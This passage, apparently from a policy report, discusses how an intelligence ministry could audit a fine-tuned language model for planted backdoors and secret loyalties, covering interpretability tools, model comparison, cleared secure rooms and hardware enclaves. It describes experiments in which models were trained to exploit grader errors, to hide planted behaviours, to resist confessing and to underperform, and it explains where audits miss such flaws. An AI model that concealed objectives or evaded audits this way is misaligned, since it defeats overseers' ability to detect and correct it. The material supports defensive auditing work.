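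| Comparison before and after fine-tuning | Activations or weights of both models | The same texts for both | Two runs per text | Subjects or behaviours that changed |

None of these methods strictly requires the original training data, so auditors can use them without access to classified data. In the experiments, however, auditors who could search the data had a large advantage.

### What the internal tools added

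Tools for inspecting a model's internals have helped auditors find planted flaws, but in published experiments they have seldom beaten searching the right training data or well-organised questioning of the model. The best-known test is a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. Its researchers trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the automatic graders used in training. They invented an academic paper listing 52 such errors, then trained the model to act on 47 of them and hide this. For example, the graders supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams with different levels of access investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it.

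Four teams are too few to show which kind of access determined success. Anthropic's researchers later repeated the exercise with AI agents as auditors, which they could run many times with different tools. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, those agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text lacked the documents about the invented paper. The successful autoencoder may therefore have worked largely as an indirect way to search for those documents.

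Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and an activation-to-text tool on general text only. They gave auditing agents different combinations of tools and counted an audit as successful if it established that the model knew it was exploiting graders' errors.

- Without training data, agents with the text tool could succeed. The sparse autoencoder did not help.
- With only the first body of training data, which contained the invented documents, a simple search found them almost immediately. The text tool added nothing.
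- With all the training data, agents did worse than with the first body alone, because they mostly searched the later material. Here the text tool improved their results.

The text tool thus made up for some of the missing data, which an auditor without clearance for the intelligence reports would want. But it did not help agents find significantly more of the individual quirks, and it worked only at a suitable layer, which the ministry's auditor would not know how to choose. The text from a version trained on a later layer mentioned particular quirks but not the graders. Anthropic also developed both the tool and the test.

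*AuditBench* covers many more models and reports less encouraging results for internal tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is close to what the ministry fears. Some models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and others from invented documents describing it, and all had further training not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

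With only a chat window, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools also used only inputs and outputs. In each, another AI model wrote many varied prompts and the agent read the replies, which raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The effect of the internal tools depended on how the audited model had been trained. For models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, five internal tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. For models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with the internal tools than with chat alone.

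Part of the problem was that the agent failed to follow up on useful evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty misled the agent, because they often admitted to faults they did not have, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such problems may shrink as agents become more capable. A cleared human expert might also use the tools better, but *AuditBench* did not test that.

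Questioning has had other successes. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the three saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. Questioning has also failed. Lamerton and Roger's techniques missed the narrow loyalties, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

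For the ministry, this suggests starting with automated questioning of the model and, if the auditor may read the intelligence reports, a search of them. Tools that inspect the model's internals are most useful when the auditor can't see the data or has a suspicious answer to explain.

### Comparing the commercial model with the ministry's version

The ministry's auditor has one advantage that most of these experiments did not allow for, which is that an earlier version of the model exists. Fine-tuning, the additional training on the reports, changed the developer's weights into the ministry's:

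W_adapted = W_base + ΔW

The auditor can examine the change ΔW directly, or run the same text x through both models and subtract the activations:

δ(x) = h_adapted(x) − h_base(x)

If δ is near zero for most subjects but large whenever a text mentions one foreign government, the auditor knows to investigate that subject. In 2025 work cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, Minder and colleagues had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only ask questions. The results of such a comparison can therefore also reveal what the secret reports were about.

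The change from fine-tuning is also sometimes much smaller than the model. Many developers fine-tune by training an add-on, called a low-rank adapter, and adding it to the original weights. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, an adapter of rank 64 has about one million adjustable numbers, compared with 67 million in the table.

This suggests that outside auditors, who need no clearance, could examine the commercial model for months with every available tool, while the cleared auditor inspects only the change. Several agencies could rely on the same outside audit. Some tools could also be used for both jobs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their activation-to-text tools transferred well between fine-tuned versions of a model, although they did not study this carefully. The ministry might therefore not have to spend days training such a tool in its secure facility.

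The division also fits the ways a saboteur might get in. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish poisoning the huge public datasets used in early training, which outsiders can attempt, from poisoning later training data, which usually takes an insider. Poisoned public data would affect the commercial model, while a dishonest ministry employee could affect only the change. The ministry's reports are an exception, because a foreign service can feed false information into them from outside.

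The argument's main weakness is that subtraction removes whatever the two models have in common. If the developer's commercial model already contains a backdoor and fine-tuning doesn't change it, both models react to the trigger in the same way and δ can stay near zero. A clean comparison therefore can't show whether the commercial model is safe, and the ministry's safety depends on how thorough the outside audit was.

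Because the outside auditors cannot use classified text, that audit could miss a flaw in the commercial model that appears only when the model processes documents with the ministry's format, code words and subjects. To check for such flaws, the cleared auditor has to test the original model on classified inputs too, so part of the work meant for outside auditors must still be done inside the secure facility.

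It is also unclear whether the encouraging results apply to fine-tuning as broad as the ministry's. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training to plant one behaviour may leave traces that are unusually easy to read. The ministry trained its model on reports about many countries and subjects, so most of the difference between the original and adapted models will be legitimate, and a small disloyal tendency could be hard to find within it. The ministry could train another version without the reports from one doubtful source and compare the two adapted models. That would isolate the source's effect much better, but it would require another training run, and someone would first have to decide which source to doubt.

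Comparing activations may not be the best way to find differences between two models. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kempf and colleagues titled *Simple LLM baselines are competitive for model diffing*, where "model diffing" means comparing two models. The auditor should at least put the same questions to both models and use a third model to look for differences in the answers.

Finally, both models have to be the correct versions. A developer may supply government customers with a different version from the one it sells to the public, in which case an audit of the public version is of little use. An attacker might also replace the approved weights with a poisoned set. To guard against this, Banerjee and Aarne recommend computing checksums, which are short fingerprints of the weights, at every stage. If the outside auditors publish the fingerprint of the model they examined,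 the ministry can check that it started from the same file. The cleared auditor still needs to run both models in the secure facility, so the developer has to allow its original weights to be brought there.

With those conditions, comparison is worth doing because it is the most efficient way to focus the limited time of security-cleared staff on what the ministry changed, and a strange difference is a good lead. But the ministry should not assume the rest of the model is free of problems unless it trusts the outside audit and has repeated the important tests on its own documents.

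### How far to trust the result

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how neural networks work, which had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It was making better progress on turning activations into text. Anthropic was already running monitors based on such tools, but the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

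Both teams are still interested in looking inside models. One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that models are getting harder to judge by what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Auditors therefore need tools for inspecting internals more than they did when most of these experiments took place, even though the tools are not yet dependable.

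For now, a finding that a model has a problem deserves more confidence than a finding that it has none. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". If the ministry's auditor suspects a trigger phrase, someone else can enter the phrase and see what the model does. A clean report can't be tested this way. The auditor may have examined the wrong layer, used the wrong texts or suspected the wrong problem, and some models may defeat internal checks altogether.

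How much this matters depends on the flaw. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish basic backdoors from sophisticated secret loyalties, in which a model schemes for someone's benefit across many situations without needing a trigger. They consider these loyalties the most serious long-term threat but judged that current models were not yet capable of them. Lamerton and Roger use a looser definition, and their small models acquired a narrow loyalty without any ability to plan. The ministry's model could therefore be disloyal well before models are able to scheme.

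Banerjee and Aarne treat audits of the model as one of four defences, along with security for the computers used in training, checks on the training data, and monitoring that can block harmful behaviour while the model is in use. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped. Only monitoring gives the ministry a chance to catch a flaw that the auditor missed.

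## Cleared auditors in secure rooms

The simplest way to audit the ministry's model is to put the weights, the intelligence reports and a few trusted people in one guarded room. Because walls, searches and background checks protect the secrets, the auditor can use any method the hardware can run, including further training.

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed secure reading rooms for commercial models after two leaks. In January 2024 a model with 70 billion weights leaked from the French company Mistral, reportedly through an employee of another firm that had received a copy. Meta's LLaMA, meant for researchers and partners, appeared on the forum 4chan a week after Meta announced it. An auditor who holds a copy of the weights poses the same risk, though neither leak came from an audit. A company could respond by letting outsiders only query its models, but that would make interpretability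 work almost impossible. In a secure reading room, auditors would have full access to the model, but they would hand over their phones at the door and carry no paper or storage devices in or out.

The proposal relies on the weights being too large to copy by hand. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes, and someone typing ten bytes a second would need more than 400 years to copy them from a screen. For the same reason, Volkov and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, a locked-down laptop that has no ports and connects only to the developer's research system. But a trigger phrase or the name of an agent is easy to memorise. The room therefore protects the weights much better than it protects the reports or the findings, whose secrecy depends on the auditors.

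*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts to rate the risks of outside evaluation. It rated reading a model's internals as a high risk for theft and accidental exposure, and permission to change them as the most dangerous kind of access, because an intruder could plant a backdoor. Auditors need that permission for steering and patching, but in a secure room they can work on a separate copy of the model. If the ministry never puts that copy into service and destroys it after the audit, most of the danger of tampering disappears.

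### How the US government plans to hold submitted models

The American scheme for reviewing models before release seems to include something like a secure room. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials showed companies a framework in August that would keep submitted models in high-security environments, log in detail who used them, and limit employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets "employees" as the developer's own staff. If so, reviewers might struggle to get help from the engineers who know the model best. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the June executive order requires protections against insider risk and disclosure.

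None of this shows that the government receives the weights. DiMolfetta points out that "access" could mean using a service the company controls, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving access to test the security of classified networks. The type of access matters when the government and the developer are in dispute. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute. A developer cannot remotely switch off a copy on an isolated network, although a court or a contract could still force the auditor to stop.

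### Building the room

US intelligence agencies call their secure rooms SCIFs, short for sensitive compartmented information facilities. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set the basic rules in Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). A much longer technical specification covers walls, doors, soundproofing, alarms and visitors. An accrediting official should review the security plans before anyone designs the room or orders materials.

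The ODNI specification distinguishes three types of area for compartmented material inside a SCIF:

- In a Type I area, people can view and process the material at workstations but may not discuss or store it.
- In a Type II area, they can also discuss it but still may not store it.
- In a Type III area, they can store it too, and everyone with unrestricted access needs approval for every compartment kept there.

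The ministry's auditors would need a Type III area because they have to keep recorded activations, trained probes and notes overnight. An engineer from the developer who lacked one or more of the approvals could visit only when the material covered by the missing approvals was locked away and nobody was discussing it. An engineer with no clearance would also need a cleared escort. Neither engineer could watch an auditor work to find out why the model had crashed.

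A new room is expensive and slow to arrange. In early 2025 the trade magazine Area Development put the average cost at $350 to $1,000 per square foot, so a room of 1,000 square feet would cost $350,000 to $1 million, excluding computers. Accreditation typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, 2025). The ministry would do better to borrow a room. Under the ODNI specification, intelligence agencies must accept one another's accredited SCIFs if those rooms have no waivers from the standard, and a form sets out the responsibilities of host and guest. Volkov and colleagues also suggest sharing rooms that universities already have.

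The standards are also changing. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence gave all SCIFs until the end of 2028 to meet Directive 705, according to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026). Stolley describes new requirements in 2025 for shielding against radio signals and other emissions, which many existing rooms could meet only if they were rebuilt. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield reports that a memo of 4 May 2026 then dropped the compliance plans. Version 1.5.1 of the specification, from 2021, remains in force, but a revision is coming and will not exempt existing rooms. Anyone who builds an audit room now may have to rebuild it within a few years.

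### Chips and software on an isolated network

A room for reading documents needs little more than desks and safes, but auditors doing interpretability work also need a lot of computing power. The 140 gigabytes of weights in the example above would not fit on one H100, a common AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and comparing two models doubles the memory needed. Recorded activations take up far more space. If one layer produces 8,192 numbers per token and each number takes two bytes, a billion tokens fill about 16 terabytes. The chips can be in a data centre approved for classified work, connected to terminals in the auditors' room by a protected line.

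The chips may be harder to get than the room. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in May 2026 that the shortage of top AI chips was especially acute at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Auditors would compete for them with the analysts and operators who want to run the models. Some agencies do have capacity for testing. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, has built a cluster of AI chips to test models, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, Congress has also called for standards for secure computing environments where intelligence agencies can test models before acquiring them.

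The network must have no internet connection, so the auditor cannot download a missing program or use an AI model that runs on a company's servers. Losing access to those models is a serious restriction because the best results in *AuditBench* came from AI agents that used other AI models to write the questions. The ministry would need a capable agent on its own classified network, preferably from a different developer. An agent built on the supplier's own model could share a loyalty with the model it was auditing, which could influence the result.

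Every program brought into the room needs a security check, since it could carry malicious code. Staff usually scan the files on a separate machine and transfer them by approved disk or through a device that lets data flow only inwards. Interpretability software often relies on dozens of free packages written by strangers, and some of the files that researchers exchange can also run code. For example, a probe saved in Python's common "pickle" format can run hidden commands when someone opens it. The auditor can avoid this by storing the probe in a format that contains only numbers. If each approval takes a week, waiting for one forgotten package could take up much of a short audit.

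### Building tools outside and carrying them in

Auditors can save time in the secure room by developing their tools beforehand on open-weight models. They can plant backdoors in such a model, practise finding them and publish the method without exposing any secrets. How much of this work carries over to the classified model depends on how closely it resembles the public one.

| What the auditor carries in | If the secret model is a fine-tuned version of the public one | If the secret model has a different design |
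|---|---|---|
| Software to record and change activations | Should work | Needs rewriting wherever the layers differ |
| A trained probe | May work, after checks on classified text | Needs retraining |
| A sparse autoencoder | May work, but could lack features for classified subjects | Needs retraining on a large body of text |
| An activation-to-text tool | Often works, in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experience | Needs retraining from copies of the secret weights |
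| Success rates from practice audits | A rough guide | A weak guide |

Trained tools fail on another model because the numbers in an activation have no fixed meaning. Suppose the secret model contained exactly the same information as the public one but arranged it along different directions, so that

h_secret = Qh_public

where Q is a rotation. A probe v trained on the public model would then compute v · Qh_public in place of v · h_public, and its answers would be meaningless. The auditor could repair the probe by running the same unclassified texts through both models, estimating Q and replacing v with Qv. Real models differ by more than a rotation, and their activations may not even have the same length, so it is usually safer to bring the labelled examples into the room and train the probe again.

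Differences in design also cause more ordinary failures. A model may split words into tokens differently, send each token through only some of its layers' components, or store its weights in a compressed form that the auditor's gradient software can't handle. The developer could prevent many of these problems by supplying a small dummy model with the same layout and random weights. The auditor could then test the software outside the secure room without seeing anything the real model has learned. But the dummy would reveal the design, which many developers also keep secret.

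Software that runs without errors may still miss the flaw. In *AuditBench*, the effect of the internal tools varied with how the researchers had trained each model, so a good record on open models is weak evidence of how the tools will perform on a secret one. The auditor should therefore plant a few known flaws in spare copies of the ministry's model and check, inside the room, whether the tools find them. This takes extra computing time and requires permission to train the model, but it is the most direct test of whether a clean result is evidence that the model has no flaws.

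### What the auditor can take out

Everything written in a strict room counts as classified until a reviewer clears it. The ODNI specification lets guards search the belongings of both visitors and regular occupants. Equipment is also hard to take out. Staff must erase the temporary memory of worn-out office machines and remove disks and other permanent memory for destruction, so an auditor will probably not get a laptop's drive back.

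Auditors usually leave their notebooks in the room's safe and ask a security officer to review a short typed summary. The officer can recognise an agent's name but may not know that a table of activations could reveal part of a report, so someone who understands interpretability should read the summary too. No procedure can erase what the auditor remembers. The White House accepted this limit in August, when it showed companies the finished framework but did not let them scan or photograph it. The companies were essentially relying on memory, according to a September *Scoop* from Axios (2026).

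### Clearing the people

With rare exceptions, only US citizens can get an American clearance. This is stricter than the deemed-export rule, which lets permanent residents see controlled technology. An investigator checks the applicant's finances, criminal record, foreign contacts and past conduct, and an official then decides whether the person is trustworthy. Approval for a compartment sometimes also requires a polygraph. An agency can grant a foreign expert limited access for a particular project, but this normally excludes Top Secret material and intelligence reports, which the ministry's auditor needs.

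The rule excludes a large part of the field. The think tank MacroPolo studied leading researchers whose papers appeared at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2022. Of those who worked at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The share of foreign nationals is probably lower than the 63% who took their first degree abroad, because some of them have since become US citizens. Citizens with close relatives in China or Russia can apply, but they often face a longer investigation and a higher chance of refusal.

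Clearance also takes months. In late 2024 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which conducts most of the investigations, reported averages of about eight months for Top Secret and four and a half for Secret, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. Nobody could recruit and clear a new specialist within the 30 days that the June executive order allows for a review, and a ministry with a similar deadline would have to choose from people who already hold clearances. Many of those people work for the agencies that want to use the models. For example, according to The Decoder, a joint task force of the NSA and US Cyber Command is assessing how to run commercial models on the most secret networks, and it draws most of its technical expertise from the NSA's AI Security Center.

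Britain and other close allies are a partial exception. US secure rooms can contain spaces for "second party" staff, meaning people from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. NCSC's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) includes rules for these spaces. A specialist from the UK's AI Security Institute could in principle join an audit this way, but the agencies that supplied the intelligence reports would still have to agree to share them with Britain.

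### Clearing the organisation

If the auditors work for a company or a charity, that organisation also needs a clearance. In the US this is called a facility clearance, though it applies to the organisation and not to a building. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the organisation for work that requires classified access, and the organisation's senior managers must get clearances too. A small research group could therefore be very good at finding backdoors and still be ineligible because it has no sponsor.

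The government also investigates whether foreigners own, control or influence the organisation. The answer depends on shareholders, lenders, directors and sources of income, so a large foreign donation could cause difficulties for a charity. Some arrangements can reduce the foreign influence:

- For a small foreign stake, the board may only have to pass a resolution that keeps the shareholder away from classified work.
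- Under a special security agreement, a foreign owner keeps some say in the business, while cleared American directors supervise security. The most sensitive information may still need separate approval.
- Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands its voting rights to cleared US citizens and keeps little beyond the right to profits.

A testing organisation founded abroad, such as London's Apollo Research, would probably have to set up an American company under one of these arrangements. That might be worthwhile for regular audits, but hardly for a single one. The auditors would therefore probably be a small number of large defence contractors that already have clearances. Some of them also sell AI systems to the same agencies, so they may have to audit a customer's model while hoping to supply the next one.

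### What auditors may publish later

People given access to compartmented information sign an agreement that requires them, for life, to submit related writing for government review before publishing it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted for review, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

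For an interpretability researcher, the review requirement covers more than the audit report. A general paper on detecting backdoors, written two years later, might draw on something the researcher learned from the ministry's model. The reviewer may be slow or cautious, and a competitor without a clearance can publish first. Researchers whose careers depend on publication have good reason to refuse these audits. The ministry could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance which methods the auditor already had and may keep writing about. But it can't sensibly promise to release a method that works only because of a classified weakness in its model.

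### Who selects, pays and can dismiss the auditor

A cleared auditor depends on the client more than an ordinary one does. In the invented case, the ministry sponsors the clearance, signs the contract, decides which compartments the auditor needs to see and controls the only room where the work can take place. If it dislikes the findings, it can end the sponsorship, the contract or the auditor's access. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a board reviewing a dismissal could not second-guess the denial of a clearance, and courts have since been very reluctant to do so. US law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful complaint to an inspector general or Congress, but an agency can let the auditor's contract expire instead.

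Letting the developer choose the auditor would not solve the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will produce meaningful oversight. Commercial auditors can discuss a dispute publicly if their contracts allow it, or work for another developer, but a cleared auditor who complained to a newspaper about suppressed findings could go to prison.

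A government testing centre doesn't need fees from developers, but it can come under political pressure. The obvious candidate in the United States is the Commerce Department's CAISI. According to CNN, it has about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, and some officials wanted to route testing through the NSA. Others replied that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. In November, officials at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre is also weak because neither developers nor the rest of the government have any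 legal duty to listen to it.

### The proposal to use research centres

Under the June 2026 executive order, the NSA's director both helps set the classified threshold for advanced models and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. In response, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposed giving part of the job to federally funded research and development centres, which are private non-profit or university-run organisations that do long-term work for a government sponsor.

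The Defense Department would name qualified centres as third-party assessors to check models against the standards. Candidates include MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and government contracts, so they would avoid most of the delays described above. Their agreements with sponsors restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as agencies do in FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services.

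The plan would improve on the current scheme, because someone other than the NSA's director would check the standard. It offers much less protection from the government itself. The Defense Department sponsors or oversees all four centres and is also a major customer for the models. The NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, so that centre would be checking the work of the agency that funds it. Sponsors review their agreements with the centres at least every five years and can decline to renew them. A centre with hundreds of other projects for the same sponsor may hesitate to embarrass it over one model.

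The centres may also lack specialists who can find a hidden loyalty in a model's activations. The Federation points to the centres' earlier work on AI and cybersecurity, but its proposal concerns tests of hacking ability, which require different skills. Another of its proposals, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, argues that such centres can recruit from the same pools as industry, unlike ordinary government offices. The centres would still have to persuade researchers to accept clearance rules and restrictions on publishing. Adding an assessor also takes time. The Federation considers the delay manageable, but an audit that involves training new tools could easily use up the 30 days.

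The ministry could still use a research centre if it gave up some of its control. It could choose the centre jointly with the developer, set aside the fee before work began and guarantee access to the room for a fixed term. If it then ended the audit early, it would have to explain why to a cleared inspector general. Britain divided control differently when it tested Huawei's equipment. The company paid for the testing centre, and a government-led board supervised it. For the ministry's model, the most important safeguard is that the ministry cannot remove the auditor on its own, since its own purchase is under examination.

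## Hardware enclaves that hide the weights from the auditor

A hardware enclave lets auditors test a model without ever holding its weights, whereas a secure room gives them the weights and relies on searches and clearances to stop them from taking a copy. The enclave is a region of a processor whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The developer sends in the weights, the auditor sends in the tests, and a program that both have approved runs the tests and releases only the result.

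This arrangement also keeps the tests secret from the developer. An auditor who uses a developer's ordinary service has to send the developer every question. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a developer that promises to keep no logs could let some of those questions slip into later training data.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* traces commercial secure-computing products back to 2004, but enclaves became practical for large models only when AI chips had the same protection. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk dates the first shipments of Nvidia's H100 with confidential computing to 2023.

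### From a key in the chip to a result

The protection starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor. The processor uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, none of the later steps can be trusted.

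When someone starts an enclave, the chip creates a second, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave puts in main memory, so an engineer with full control of the machine sees only scrambled data there. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it saves to disk. Large models also need AI chips (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor. The H100 and its successors can form their own enclave, and the GPU and main processor then exchange encrypted data.

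Encrypted memory would be no help if the program inside sent the weights to a stranger, so both parties need proof of what is running. As the enclave starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next one before handing over control. This is called measurement. If L₁ is the firmware, L₂ the operating system and so on, and H is a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, the chain works roughly like this:

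mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, H(Lᵢ))

Changing a single character in any layer changes the final value of m. The chip then signs a report, called an attestation, which contains the measurements, the firmware version and a new public key k. The private half of k exists only inside the enclave. Before sending anything secret, each party makes four checks:

1. The signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificates.
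2. The report contains a random number that the party has just supplied, so nobody is replaying an old report.
3. The measurements match the software that the parties agreed on.
4. The firmware is recent enough to lack known flaws.

If the report passes, the developer can release the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on a separate server. That server checks the attestation, encrypts the decryption key with k so that only this enclave can use it, and sends it to the enclave. The auditor can send tests through a channel protected in the same way.

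In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, both parties then approve the code, the enclave runs it, and the result goes to the party they chose beforehand. They can also publish a signed result for outsiders to check, as *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes. The parties must also decide how much a result may contain, because activations in bulk can reveal the weights.

Deletion takes little work because the chip destroys the temporary key when the enclave stops, and nobody can then read what remains in memory. But encrypted copies of the weights may survive elsewhere, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could keep one until someone steals the key or breaks the encryption. The same would be true of encrypted intelligence reports, which may have to stay secret for decades.

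The measurements cover the software but not the weights, which are loaded afterwards as data. A developer could therefore load a cleaned-up model and still pass all four checks. To prevent this, the approved program also has to compute the weights' fingerprint so that the auditor can check it against the ministry's model.

### Code that the parties want to hide

For the third check to be useful, the auditor must know what the measured software does, because a matching fingerprint shows only that the program is unchanged. Both parties should therefore be able to read the source code and confirm that the running program was made from it. If the developer alone compiles the program, the auditor cannot be sure that the developer added nothing. The best solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Without one, Pattern Labs and Anthropic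 suggest analysing the compiled program or using one that a third party has built and checked.

The code is often secret too. The developer's code for running the model reveals the model's design, and the auditor's code may reveal what the auditor suspects. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list. The list would contain public functions that do arithmetic, such as adding two tables of numbers, and exclude any that can send data out of the enclave. The enclave software would check the hidden parts and confirm to the other party that they follow this rule.

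That does more to protect secrets than to ensure the result is correct. Hidden code that cannot send anything out can still use ordinary arithmetic to recognise a certain type of question and alter the answer. An auditor who wants to keep test questions private may be able to accept that risk, but one who suspects the developer of planting a backdoor should not accept hidden code between the weights and the answers.

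### The Gemini pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first test of a proprietary model in which the developer and the evaluator kept their secrets from each other. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to an exam in which the student cannot see the questions in advance. The test ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on a single H100 in Google's cloud. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software used to submit and approve code.

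Two organisations tested the model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as nuclear and biological hazards, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies and had its own staff grade them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used a private set of prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither organisation could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the replies.

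The pilot was a black-box evaluation. The evaluators tested the model's answers and did not read or change its activations. Trask and colleagues report no scores from it. The pilot was new because organisations entrusted real secrets to the enclave. In an earlier trial of the same approach in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public biology dataset, so a leak would have harmed nobody.

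Trask and colleagues are open about what was missing in 2026:

- Google's code for running Gemini contained proprietary parts that would have taken too much work to replace. AVERI could not inspect all of the code, and the allowed list could not cover all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders cannot reproduce the individual builds, because these require private signing keys.
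- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Google made the model, wrote the hidden code, ran the cloud and took part in verifying the enclave. Normally, a cloud provider and a chip manufacturer would have to conspire to defeat an enclave, but AVERI had less protection because it relied on the company under test to confirm what was running. The pilot is good evidence that an enclave can stop test questions from entering a developer's training data through accident or carelessness, but it would not have settled a suspicion that Google was cheating.

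Some of this can be fixed. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype for Intel processors and H100s that lets users verify the different sources of trust separately. In a test with a small Llama model, the prototype increased GPU time per request by less than 10%. The obstacles posed by legal agreements and code review will take longer to remove. Trask and colleagues found that these had replaced computing power as the main bottleneck.

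### Reading activations inside an enclave

Interpretability work is hard to do inside an enclave. Engineers design enclaves to keep anyone from watching the computation, and they disable the debugging tools that would normally show what a program is doing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explicitly exclude interpretability research from their design. An auditor who wants to read activations has to include the code for doing so in the approved program.

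*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard method in which the enclave would offer a fixed set of operations on the model's internals without revealing the weights, and another system would control what left the enclave. The paper describes enclave technology as ready for production, but engineers still have to build and test the part that auditors would use.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested a version of the idea. Alejandro Tlaie, who co-wrote the list of audit methods cited earlier, ran the open-source tool vllm-lens in an enclave with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs. The tool, from the UK's AI Security Institute, attaches hooks, small pieces of code that copy the activations as each layer runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the enclave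 made this 33 to 38% slower. They work for Tinfoil, which sells enclave computing and hosted the test, so they have an interest in its success.

McCann-Sayles and Verma measured the enclave's overhead separately from that of the hooks. The times in the table seem to come from a second model, which they do not name. They report the percentages for GLM-5.1 separately, for two of the setups.

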